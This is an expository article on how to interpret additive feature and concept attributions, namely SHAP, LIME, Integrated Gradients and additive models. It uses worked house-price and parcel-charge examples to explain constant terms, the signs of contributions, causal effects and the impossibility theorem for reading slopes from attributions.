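# Interpreting additive feature and concept attributions: intercepts, signed weights and causal readings

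## What an additive explanation is

An additive explanation expresses one output of a predictive model as a constant term plus a signed amount, called a contribution, for each input feature or each concept that a person could name. The output might be a price, a credit score or the probability that an image shows a zebra. People use such sums because many models are hard to read. A neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees has no short formula, whereas a constant and a handful of signed numbers fit on one line. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, list clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemical binding among the applications where researchers rely on them.

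### The form of the sum

The standard definition comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Beside the model $f$ that needs explaining they put a second, much simpler model $g$, which they call the explanation model:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

$M$ is the number of features in the explanation. Each $z_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent. The constant term $\phi_0$ is the value of $g$ when every feature is absent. The contribution $\phi_i$ is the change in $g$ when feature $i$ goes from absent to present. When every feature is present, $g$ equals $\phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$, which should match $f(x)$, the model's output for the input $x$ being explained.

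The definition fixes only the form of $g$, so it doesn't guarantee that $g$ matches the model's output exactly. Lundberg and Lee treat an exact match as a further property, local accuracy, which a method may lack. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) makes the match part of the definition. Bilodeau and colleagues call this property completeness, the more common name.

Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so every method has a rule for handling one. For text, the rule may set a word's count to zero. For images, it may paint a patch grey or give it the average colour of its neighbours. One older method retrains the model without the feature. The choice of rule affects the attributions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that no method is free of assumptions of this kind.

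A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as a floor area, a pixel or a word count. A concept is a property that people have a word for, such as stripes or a polite tone, and it need not be an input. A concept explanation requires first locating the concept in the model's internal representation. A number for how strongly the concept is present then usually replaces the on-off switch.

### A house-price model

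Suppose a model predicts the price of a house, in thousands, from its area in square metres and its age in years:

$$\text{price} = 100 + 2 \cdot \text{area} - 3 \cdot \text{age}$$

In the data the average area is 80 and the average age is 20. The model is linear, so its average prediction equals its prediction for the average house: 100 + 160 − 60 = 200. For a house of 100 square metres that is 10 years old, the output is 100 + 200 − 30 = 270. The additive explanation of that output is

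$$270 = 200 + 40 + 30$$

with 40 for area and 30 for age.

Here, an absent feature takes its average value. With both features absent, the input is the average house and the output is 200. Switching area on replaces its average of 80 with 100 and raises the output to 240. Switching age on then replaces its average of 20 with 10 and raises the output to 270. Taking age first gives 230 and then 270, so each feature adds the same amount in either order, as in any linear model. When features interact, the order matters, and methods built on Shapley values average over all orders.

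The 2 and the −3 are coefficients, or slopes, and are the same for every house. The 40 and the 30 are contributions, which are specific to this house. Age contributes +30 despite its negative coefficient because the house is ten years younger than average. A second house, of 60 square metres and 30 years old, has a predicted price of 130, which splits into 200 − 40 − 30. Merrick and Taly recommend reading contributions as contrasts with a point of comparison. The first house's contributions explain why its predicted price is 270 rather than 200, and a different point of comparison would give different contributions and a different constant.

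This is also the difference between a local and a global explanation. A local explanation concerns the output for one input, while a global explanation describes how features affect the output across a population of inputs. For the house model, the formula with its two coefficients is a complete global explanation, and 200 + 40 + 30 is a local one. Analysts often rank features globally by averaging the sizes of many local contributions, but these averages no longer add up to any particular output.

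### From regression to SHAP

The sum dates back to linear regression, where the prediction is an intercept plus each variable's coefficient times its value. Additive models replace each feature's straight line with a curve, but the prediction is still a constant plus one term per feature. Neither needs a separate explanation model, since the terms can be read directly from the model. Forests and neural networks are not built as sums of one term per feature, so researchers had to construct the sum afterwards.

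Some of them started from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee trace its use on predictions through Lipovetsky and Conklin, who applied it in 2001 to regressions with correlated variables, to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The latter two had already noted that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is how the 40 and the 30 were calculated.

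*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which imitates a complex model with a simple one, called a surrogate. LIME takes one input, switches off random parts of it, and records the complex model's output for each altered copy. It then fits the surrogate, a linear model with few terms, to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the features the complex model uses, which may be unreadable, from the components the explanation shows, such as the presence of a word. They also warn that a surrogate can be faithful near one input and wrong elsewhere. *midr* (2025) points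 out that LIME has the additive form when its components mark whether a word or an image segment is available.

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, sketched how these lines of work share one representation. A year later they named the class additive feature attribution methods and counted six existing methods as members: LIME, three methods based on Shapley values, and two (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation) that pass contributions backwards through a neural network. They also proved that, given a fixed rule for treating features as absent, only Shapley values have three properties together: the contributions add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters as much or more. They called their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive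 exPlanations. LIME with its usual settings can violate these properties, so its contributions need not add up to the output.

### Four questions about one sum

A person who sees 270 = 200 + 40 + 30 may want to know any of four things, and people ordinarily use a different kind of sentence to express each.

1. How does this output divide up? "Of the 70 thousand by which this estimate exceeds the average, 40 goes to area and 30 to age."
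2. How would the model respond to a changed input? "Type in 110 square metres instead of 100 and the estimate goes up to 290."
3. How does the feature go with the outcome in the data? "In last year's sales, the older houses fetched less."
4. What would changing the feature do in the world? "Build on another ten square metres and the house will sell for 20 thousand more."

The sum answers only the question about division, and it does so by construction. The method sets the contributions so that they add up, relative to a stated constant and a stated rule for absence, and anyone can check the addition. Answering the other questions requires the model itself, the data, or knowledge of how house prices are determined.

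In the house model, dividing each contribution by the feature's difference from its average gives the coefficient, which is the model's response to a one-unit increase in that feature: 40/20 = 2 for area and 30/(−10) = −3 for age. Treating the contributions themselves as the model's response leads to mistakes even in this model. Age contributes +30, although the output falls as age increases. A house of exactly 80 square metres, the average, has an area contribution of zero, but each additional square metre still adds 2.

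When features interact, the output can't be divided this way. In a study of how people assign credit, Lundberg and Lee used a toy sickness score that is 5 for fever alone or cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, an even split of the 2 gives each symptom +1, even though removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond toy examples. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that satisfy completeness and treat each feature separately when a model has no interactions. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing about whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the given input. This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so some such inferences may still be right, but they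 need other support, most obviously from running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, a conclusion that such values do not justify.

The model's response can also differ from the pattern in the data. The coefficient of −3 is the difference in predicted price, in thousands, for each extra year of age between houses of the same area. Suppose that older houses in the sales records tend to be larger, by two square metres for every extra year. Average prices then rise with age by −3 + 2 × 2 = 1 thousand a year, so the sentence "the older houses fetched less" is false, even though the model subtracts 3 for every year. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether an explanation should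 follow the model or the data depends on the application.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues distinguish prediction tasks from causal tasks. A prediction task only requires outputs close to the true outcomes on data like the training data, so any stable correlation helps. The goal of a causal task is to find out whether changing a feature would change the outcome. A model can predict very well and still be useless for this. Such a model is good enough for an estate agent who wants to value a house, but not for an owner who wants to know whether building an extension would raise the house's value.

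### Intervention, confounder, direct and total effect

Discussing that owner's question requires a few terms from the theory of causation, most of them in the form the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes this as $do(X = x)$ to distinguish it from observing that $X$ equals $x$. Looking up the prices of houses that have 110 square metres is observation, while enlarging this house to 110 square metres is intervention. Pearl's example is that we cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

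A causal graph records an analyst's assumptions about which variables influence which others. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly influences. A graph for the houses might have arrows from area and age to price, and from district to both area and price, because better districts have larger houses and better schools. District is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature and the outcome. The model has no column for district, so its coefficient of 2 for area may include some of what buyers pay for the schools. Extending a house does not change its district, so an extra square metre might add only 1 to the price.

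More sales records of the same kind would not reveal this. Pearl argues that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, and that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. The conclusion depends on that assumption just as much when the sample is larger.

Even with the confounder removed, "the effect of area" can mean two things. The total effect of a variable is how the outcome changes when someone sets the variable and lets all the consequences follow. The direct effect is how the outcome changes when someone changes the variable and holds everything else fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy itself raises the risk, so the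 total effect may be smaller than the direct effect or even have the opposite sign. Which effect matters depends on the purpose. A lawsuit over hiring discrimination concerns the direct effect of sex or race on the decision, with qualifications held equal. A health service deciding whether to offer a drug to patients as they actually live needs the total effect.

The extension is a similar case if it takes up part of the garden. Suppose buyers would pay 10 thousand more for ten extra square metres if the garden were unchanged, but 4 thousand less for the loss of a strip of garden. The direct effect of the extra area is then 10 thousand, and the total effect is 6 thousand. The model's estimate rises by 20 thousand when the area entered is 110 square metres instead of 100. The contribution of 40 thousand compares the house as it stands with one of average size, so it doesn't measure the effect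 of adding those ten metres.

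## How the signed contributions are computed and what their signs mean

An additive explanation can take its contributions from the model's own formula (additive models), a surrogate that imitates the model (LIME), an average over the orders in which features join (Shapley values), or gradients added up along a path (Integrated Gradients). For the house-price model, every method except LIME gives 40 for area and 30 for age. The methods can disagree more widely in models with interactions. Even where they agree, a plus sign does not necessarily mean that a higher value of the feature gives a higher output.

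### Additive models

In symbols, an additive model has the form

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Training fits the curves $f_j$, called shape functions, to the data, and an analyst can plot each one. To explain one output, the analyst reads the height of each curve at the input's value.

The heights of the curves are ambiguous, because adding 10 to one curve and subtracting 10 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. This is usually resolved by shifting each curve so that it averages zero over the data, which makes the constant equal to the average prediction. The contribution of feature $j$ is then $f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$, where $E$ is the average over the data. Completeness holds automatically because the explanation uses the model's own terms.

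Even here the sign of a contribution can differ from the sign of the slope. Suppose the shape function for age starts at 0, falls by 3 thousand a year up to 40 years, and then rises by 1 thousand a year because very old houses have period charm. At 60 years it stands at −120 + 20 = −100 thousand. If it averages −50 thousand over the data, age contributes −50 thousand to the predicted price of a 60-year-old house, even though that price rises with each further year.

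### LIME

LIME has to build its terms from the model's answers. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe what the default software does with a table of numerical features:

1. It divides the range of each feature into bins, by default four, each holding a quarter of the training data.
2. It generates altered inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For each feature it picks a bin at random and then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin.
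3. It records the complex model's output $f(x_i)$ for each altered input. It also sets $z_{ij} = 1$ if feature $j$ is still in the same bin as in the original input, and $z_{ij} = 0$ otherwise.
4. It gives each altered input the weight $\pi_i = \exp(-\lVert \mathbf{1} - z_i \rVert^2 / 2\nu^2)$. The squared distance is the number of features that left their bins, and the bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls as that number grows.
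5. It fits the linear surrogate by choosing the $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \Omega(\beta)$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on large coefficients. In the original input every switch is on, so $\beta_j$ is both a coefficient of the surrogate and the contribution of feature $j$. It belongs to a statement such as "the age is between 0 and 10 years", and it compares that range with the other ranges.

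The house model shows how much this matters. Suppose that ages in the data run evenly from 0 to 40 years and areas from 40 to 120 square metres. The ten-year-old house falls in the youngest quarter, where the average age is 5, while the average age in the other three quarters is 25. With many samples and no penalty, the coefficient for age is −3 × (5 − 25) = +60. The area of 100 falls in the bin from 80 to 100, which averages 90, against 76.7 for the other bins, so the coefficient for area is 2 × 13.3 = 26.7. The constant term comes to 178.3, and the explanation is

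$$265 = 178.3 + 26.7 + 60$$

The model's output for this house is 270, but the surrogate reproduces the output for a house in the middle of both bins, so LIME lacks completeness even for a linear model. LIME also ranks age above area, whereas area ranks first by the model's centred terms.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved what happens for linear models in general. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), analyses a variant of the method whose weights depend on the ordinary distance between the altered and the original input. If the model has slopes $a_j$, then with enough samples LIME's coefficients are, with high probability, close to

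$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j)}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of the total weight that falls inside the input's bin, and $\theta_j$ is the difference in height of a rescaled bell curve between the two edges of the bin. Rearranged, the formula equals $a_j$ times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside. LIME's coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope, but the factor is negative whenever the bin lies low in the range, which is why age came out at +60.

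A feature that a linear model ignores has slope zero, so LIME gives it a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The sizes of the other coefficients are less reliable, and Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into them. They ran LIME twenty times on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that the model ignores. The coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were close to 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. When they changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ vanished, because at that bandwidth the averages inside and outside the bin are equal.

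Garreau and von Luxburg later extended the proportionality result to the default weights and to arbitrary bins. They also showed that the explanation depends on the input only through its bins, so two houses in the same bins get the same contributions, while changing a house's features enough to move it into a different bin can change its contributions completely. For tree-based models, they found artefacts that can mislead a user.

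On text, the procedure has no bins. LIME picks a random number of distinct words, deletes every occurrence of them, and lets the surrogate's switches record which words remain. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied linear models that score a document by its TF-IDF values. The TF-IDF value of a word is high when the word is frequent in the document and rare in the rest of the collection. If the model multiplies the value $\phi_j$ of word $j$ by $\lambda_j$, then LIME's coefficient is approximately

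$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

The factor of 1.36 arises because the software rescales each document's TF-IDF vector to length one, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. On average, a remaining word's value rises by a factor of about 1.22, or about 1.15 when a second given word also remains. The formula for the coefficient combines these factors as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, many samples and a document with many distinct words, none of which dominates. The measured coefficients still matched the formula closely in 100 runs on a document of 29 distinct words with the default bandwidth.

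The sign is easier to interpret for such a text model than for a table. An absent word has the value zero and a present word has a positive value, so the contribution has the same sign as $\lambda_j$. This doesn't necessarily hold for other models. The coefficient's sign can also depend on the bandwidth. In one experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

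### Shapley values

The Shapley value replaces the fitted surrogate with an average. It starts from a value function $v(S)$, which gives the expected output when the model has only the features in the set $S$. For interventional Shapley values, the features in $S$ keep the values of the explained input, and the background data supply the rest:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The contribution of feature $i$ is then

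$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In the toy sickness score of the previous section, fever adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes after cough, so its Shapley value is the average, +1.

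Completeness holds because the steps in each order add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$, and so their averages across orders do too. In any one order, the first feature moves the expected output away from the base value $v(\emptyset)$, which is the model's average output over the background data. Each later feature moves it again, and the last one brings it to $f(x)$.

Many other rules also divide the total completely. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the axioms that single out the Shapley value among them:

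- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same contribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: for the sum of two value functions, each feature gets the sum of its two contributions.

For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ the average is easy to work out. Filling the absent features from the background data and averaging gives

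$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j E[X_j]$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, its term $\beta_i E[X_i]$ changes to $\beta_i x_i$ and every other term stays the same. The change is $\beta_i x_i - \beta_i E[X_i]$ whatever $S$ contains. All the brackets in the formula are therefore equal, the weights add up to one, and

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - E[X_i])$$

This rule produces the 40 and the 30 in the house example. A contribution has the same sign as the slope when the feature is above its average and the opposite sign when it is below. In a linear model, a positive contribution from age can therefore mean either that the predicted price rises with age and the house is older than average, or that the predicted price falls with age and the house is newer than average.

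The general formula requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets, more than a million of them for twenty features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids most of that work by turning the task into a regression like LIME's. It samples sets of features, estimates $v(S)$ for each by filling the absent features from the background data, and fits a linear surrogate whose switches mark the present features. Each set gets the weight

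$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

When the surrogate is fitted to all the sets with these weights, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a set of one feature weighs 70 times as much as a set of five, and a set of nine weighs as much as a set of one. Unlike LIME's weights, these therefore don't measure closeness to the explained input. The formula gives the empty and full sets infinite weight, so KernelSHAP requires the surrogate to match the base value on the empty set and the model's output on the full set. The contributions therefore still add up to the difference between the output and the base value when KernelSHAP samples only some of the sets, although the individual contributions are then approximate. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that KernelSHAP also differs from LIME in not dividing features into bins.

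### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, suits models whose slopes a computer can calculate, such as neural networks. The user picks a baseline $x'$, for instance a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input $x$, calculates the model's slope in each feature at points along the way, averages these slopes, and multiplies each average by the distance the feature has travelled:

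$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

At each small step along the line, the change in the output is the sum of each feature's slope times the distance that feature moves. Over the whole line these changes add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the sum is complete with the baseline's output as its constant term. This argument needs a sufficiently smooth model. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original paper's claim of completeness is false in general but holds if, for example, the model has continuous slopes everywhere. The argument doesn't apply to a function such as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a kink, and so no well-defined slope, at every point of that line.

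For the house model with the average house as baseline, the slopes are constant, so the contributions are again 2 × 20 = 40 and −3 × (−10) = 30. Any complete method that treats the features of an additive model separately must give the same result, because each feature's contribution has to equal the change in its own term between the baseline and the input. When features interact, complete methods can disagree. For example, $f = x_1^2 x_2$ equals 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the point (1, 1). The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output is zero unless both are present. Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. Both pairs of contributions add up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either method.

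### Slope, contribution and removal

In the house model, a feature's contribution differs from its slope but equals the effect of removing the feature. Resetting the area to its average of 80 lowers the predicted price from 270 to 230, and this drop of 40 is the contribution of area. If the model includes a product of two features, the contribution no longer equals the effect of removal either.

Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where the two features are independent and each averages zero. For the input (−2, −3), the output is 6. The average output over the data is 0, and so is the expected output when only one feature is present, because the other factor then averages zero. If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 0 and $x_2$ contributes 6. The amounts are reversed if $x_2$ is added first. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature +3, so the explanation is 6 = 0 + 3 + 3. Integrated Gradients with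 the baseline (0, 0) gives the same split.

The +3 for $x_1$ is a Shapley value, the average of two effects. Changing $x_1$ from its average of 0 to its actual value of −2 adds nothing to the output if $x_2$ is at its average, and adds 6 if $x_2$ is at its actual value. So +3 is not the effect of removing $x_1$, which lowers the output by 6. The plus sign also doesn't mean that increasing $x_1$ increases the output, since raising $x_1$ from −2 to −1 lowers the output from 6 to 3. The removal effects of the two features add up to 12, twice the output, while their Shapley values add up to 6.

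The three quantities can differ even in a model without interactions. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature contributes +2. Any change in $x$ would lower this person's score, because 2 is the maximum. Yet they might well conclude from their above-average value and positive contribution that a higher value would raise it.

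| Feature and model | Slope at the input | Contribution | Fall in output when the feature is set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 100, house model | 2 | +40 | 40 |
| Age 10, house model | −3 | +30 | 30 |
| $x_1 = -2$ in $x_1 x_2$ | −3 | +3 | 6 |
| $x_2 = -3$ in $x_1 x_2$ | −2 | +3 | 6 |
| $x = 1$ in $2 - (x-1)^2$ | 0 | +2 | 1 |

### The impossibility theorem

These cases leave open whether the slope could still be recovered from the contributions, perhaps by looking at all of them together or by using a threshold other than zero. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues from the previous section settles this for a large class of models and every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that for a model $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the same contribution as it would if the model were $f_j$ alone. The constant term may be the average output over the background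 data or the output of a single baseline.

Interventional Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients where the model is smooth enough. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, the plain gradient, or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values, which fill in absent features according to their correlation with the present ones, but leave the proof to future work.

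The theorem concerns a reader who uses a statistical test to choose between two hypotheses about what the model does when one feature moves within a given distance of its current value, for example that the output rises or that it falls. The reader applies some rule to the contributions to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. A reader who ignores the contributions and guesses gets a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1, for example one half each when tossing a fair coin. By the theorem, no rule achieves a sum above 1 for complete and linear methods.

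In a model with a single feature, age, completeness makes the contribution of age equal to the height of the model's curve at age 10 minus the curve's average height. The curve can fall, rise or stay flat between ages 8 and 12, and age will still contribute +30 if the curve for older houses brings the average to exactly 30 below the height at age 10. These models give the same contribution but respond differently to a small change in age. Two models that are identical between ages 8 and 12 can also give contributions of +30 and −30 if their curves differ for older houses.

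The construction shows which assumptions the theorem needs. The feature must vary continuously around its current value, and the background data must include some values outside the interval in question. The model class must also contain functions that take any chosen shape near the current value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this last condition, but linear models don't. For a linear model, you can calculate the slope from the contribution and the feature's distance from its average.

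Under these assumptions, the contributions alone don't reliably show the direction of the model's response to a feature, or whether the model responds to it at all. The theorem doesn't change how the contributions divide the output. Interventional Shapley values satisfy both of its requirements, but people can't reliably infer the model's response from them. Surveys sometimes misreport the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

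A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They considered the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable background data, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of these models. The main theorem does not apply to this class because it is far too simple.

They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, ten networks for each, and explained the outputs for 20 test inputs per network. They used the explanations to judge whether the output was higher on average after increasing a feature than after decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by running the network on 20 copies of the input with the feature shifted by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and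 Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not consistently. On images, every method was close to guessing.

These results are a reason not to read slopes from contributions, but gradients aren't a general substitute. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but a user may care about larger ones. The safe procedure is to run the model on changed inputs, which can require a lot of computation. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

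### Are Shapley values informative for non-additive models?

Kumar and colleagues go further and question whether the Shapley value is a sensible measure for models that aren't sums. They object to the additivity axiom, which is clearly useful when a model is itself a sum, such as a forest that averages many trees, because the trees' contributions then add up to the forest's. For other models, they argue, the sum of two games has little meaning, and game theorists have themselves described the axiom as a mathematical convenience.

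Without additivity, other rules are allowed, such as one that gives zero to every dummy feature and splits the total equally among the others. In the house example, this rule would give 35 thousand each to area and age, and it would do the same for any house with that predicted price if both features differ from their averages. Few people would accept this as an explanation of a linear model. Yet for a product of $d$ independent features that each average zero, the Shapley value itself gives every feature $f(x)/d$, whatever the values of the features. At the input (−0.01, −600), the product is again 6 and each feature again gets +3, although the slope is −600 for the first feature and −0.01 for the second. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, for anyone who wants to know which change in the data would move the prediction most, the Shapley value is as uninformative here as the equal split is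 for a linear model.

Splitting the 6 equally is a fair way to divide the output of a product, because the output is zero whenever either factor takes its average value, however large the other factor is. The split doesn't help a person who wants a higher output, because each contribution is an average over many hypothetical switches and doesn't correspond to any particular action. Methods that search directly for a changed input with the desired output suit that person better.

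### Irrelevant features with non-zero contributions

A related objection comes from formal explainability, which uses logic to explain predictions. It looks for a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no such set. Even in very small models, irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

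Suppose a shop's model predicts the charge for a parcel. Members always pay 1. Non-members pay 0 if they collect the parcel and 4 if the shop posts it. All four combinations of membership and delivery method are equally common in the background data. For a member who collects, the delivery method is irrelevant because membership alone guarantees the charge of 1.

The average charge is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.5. If membership comes first, it lowers the expected charge from 1.5 to 1, and collection then changes nothing. If collection comes first, it lowers the expected charge from 1.5 to 0.5, and membership then raises it to 1. Membership therefore gets the average of −0.5 and +0.5, which is 0, while collection gets the average of 0 and −1, which is −0.5:

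$$1 = 1.5 + 0 - 0.5$$

Collection gets the whole difference from the average, even though membership alone determines this customer's charge. The contributions also depend on charges that no member pays. If the shop raises the postage for non-members from 4 to 8, the contribution of membership becomes −0.5 and that of collection −1, although every member still pays the same as before.

One reply starts from the contrastive reading that Merrick and Taly recommend, in which the contributions explain why the charge is 1 rather than the average of 1.5. The mode of delivery does matter for that comparison, because customers who collect pay an average of 0.5 and the others pay an average of 2.5. On this view the arithmetic is sound, and the mistake is to rank features by the size of their contributions and call the result relevance. The reply is correct, but accepting it means also accepting that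 a contribution of zero is no evidence that a feature is unimportant for the prediction.

Another reply is to explain a different quantity. Formal explainability is concerned with whether the prediction stays the same, so the value function could use a score that is 1 when the charge equals 1 and 0 otherwise. In the original example, the base value is then 0.5, membership gets +0.5 and collection gets 0, which agrees with the logical analysis. This doesn't work in every case. If non-members pay 1 for postage and 0 for collection, the mode of delivery is still irrelevant for the member who collects. The new score gives membership 3/8 and collection −1/8, so the ranking is sensible, but the irrelevant feature still has a nonzero contribution. A user who needs to know which features guarantee a prediction has to test that directly, by fixing some features and letting the others vary.

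## What the constant term represents

The contributions in an additive explanation measure departures from a point of comparison, and the constant term is the output that goes with that point. Each method has its own point of comparison, so the constant takes different values for the same model and the same input. Here are five versions for the house of 100 square metres that is ten years old, with a predicted price of 270 thousand:

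| Constant | What it describes | Value | Area | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression intercept | the output with every feature at zero | 100 | +200 | −30 | 270 |
| Centred intercept of an additive model | the average prediction over the data | 200 | +40 | +30 | 270 |
| Shapley base value | the average output over the background data | 200 | +40 | +30 | 270 |
| Baseline output in Integrated Gradients | the output for one chosen input, here a new house of 60 square metres | 220 | +80 | −30 | 270 |
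| LIME's intercept | the surrogate's prediction with every switch off | 178.3 | +26.7 | +60 | 265 |

The regression intercept of 100 is the predicted price of a brand-new house with no floor area. No such house exists, and the smallest area in the data is 40 square metres, so the 100 is an extrapolation of the fitted plane and has no meaning as a price. If an analyst instead measures area as square metres above 80 and age as years above 20, the intercept becomes 200 and the predictions stay the same.

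The centred intercept and the Shapley base value are both averages, and they are equal for an additive model if the same data are used for centring and as the background. Lundberg and Lee describe the base value as the prediction one would make without knowing any feature. It is the average output, which in general differs from the output for the average input. For the model $2 - (x-1)^2$ in the previous section, the average output is 0, but the output for the average input, $x = 0$, is 1. This distinction mattered for DeepSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for neural networks, which originally compared each input with a single reference, the average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) instead compared each input with every background input and averaged the results, and proved that this gives the Shapley values for the whole background.

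In Integrated Gradients, the constant is the model's output for a single baseline input. For an image this is often the score for a black picture, and for a text it may be the score for an empty string. The constant alone doesn't identify the baseline. Sarpong and Commey explain the output of $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), first with the baseline (0, 0) and then with (1, 0). The constant is 0 both times, but the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1/2 and 1/2 with the first baseline and 0 and 1 with the second.

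LIME's intercept depends on what "off" means for the type of data. For a text, it means that the word is gone. In a table, it means that the feature lies outside the explained input's bin. The theorem by Garreau and von Luxburg on linear models also covers the intercept, which with many samples is close to

$$\beta_0 = f(\tilde\mu) + \sum_j \frac{a_j \theta_j}{1 - \alpha_j}$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the weighted average of the altered inputs and the other symbols are those of the previous section. Each fraction $\theta_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ is the distance from $\tilde\mu_j$ to the feature's weighted average outside the bin. The intercept is therefore the model's output for an input with every feature at its average outside the bin. In the house example these averages are 76.7 square metres and 25 years, and 100 + 153.3 − 75 = 178.3.

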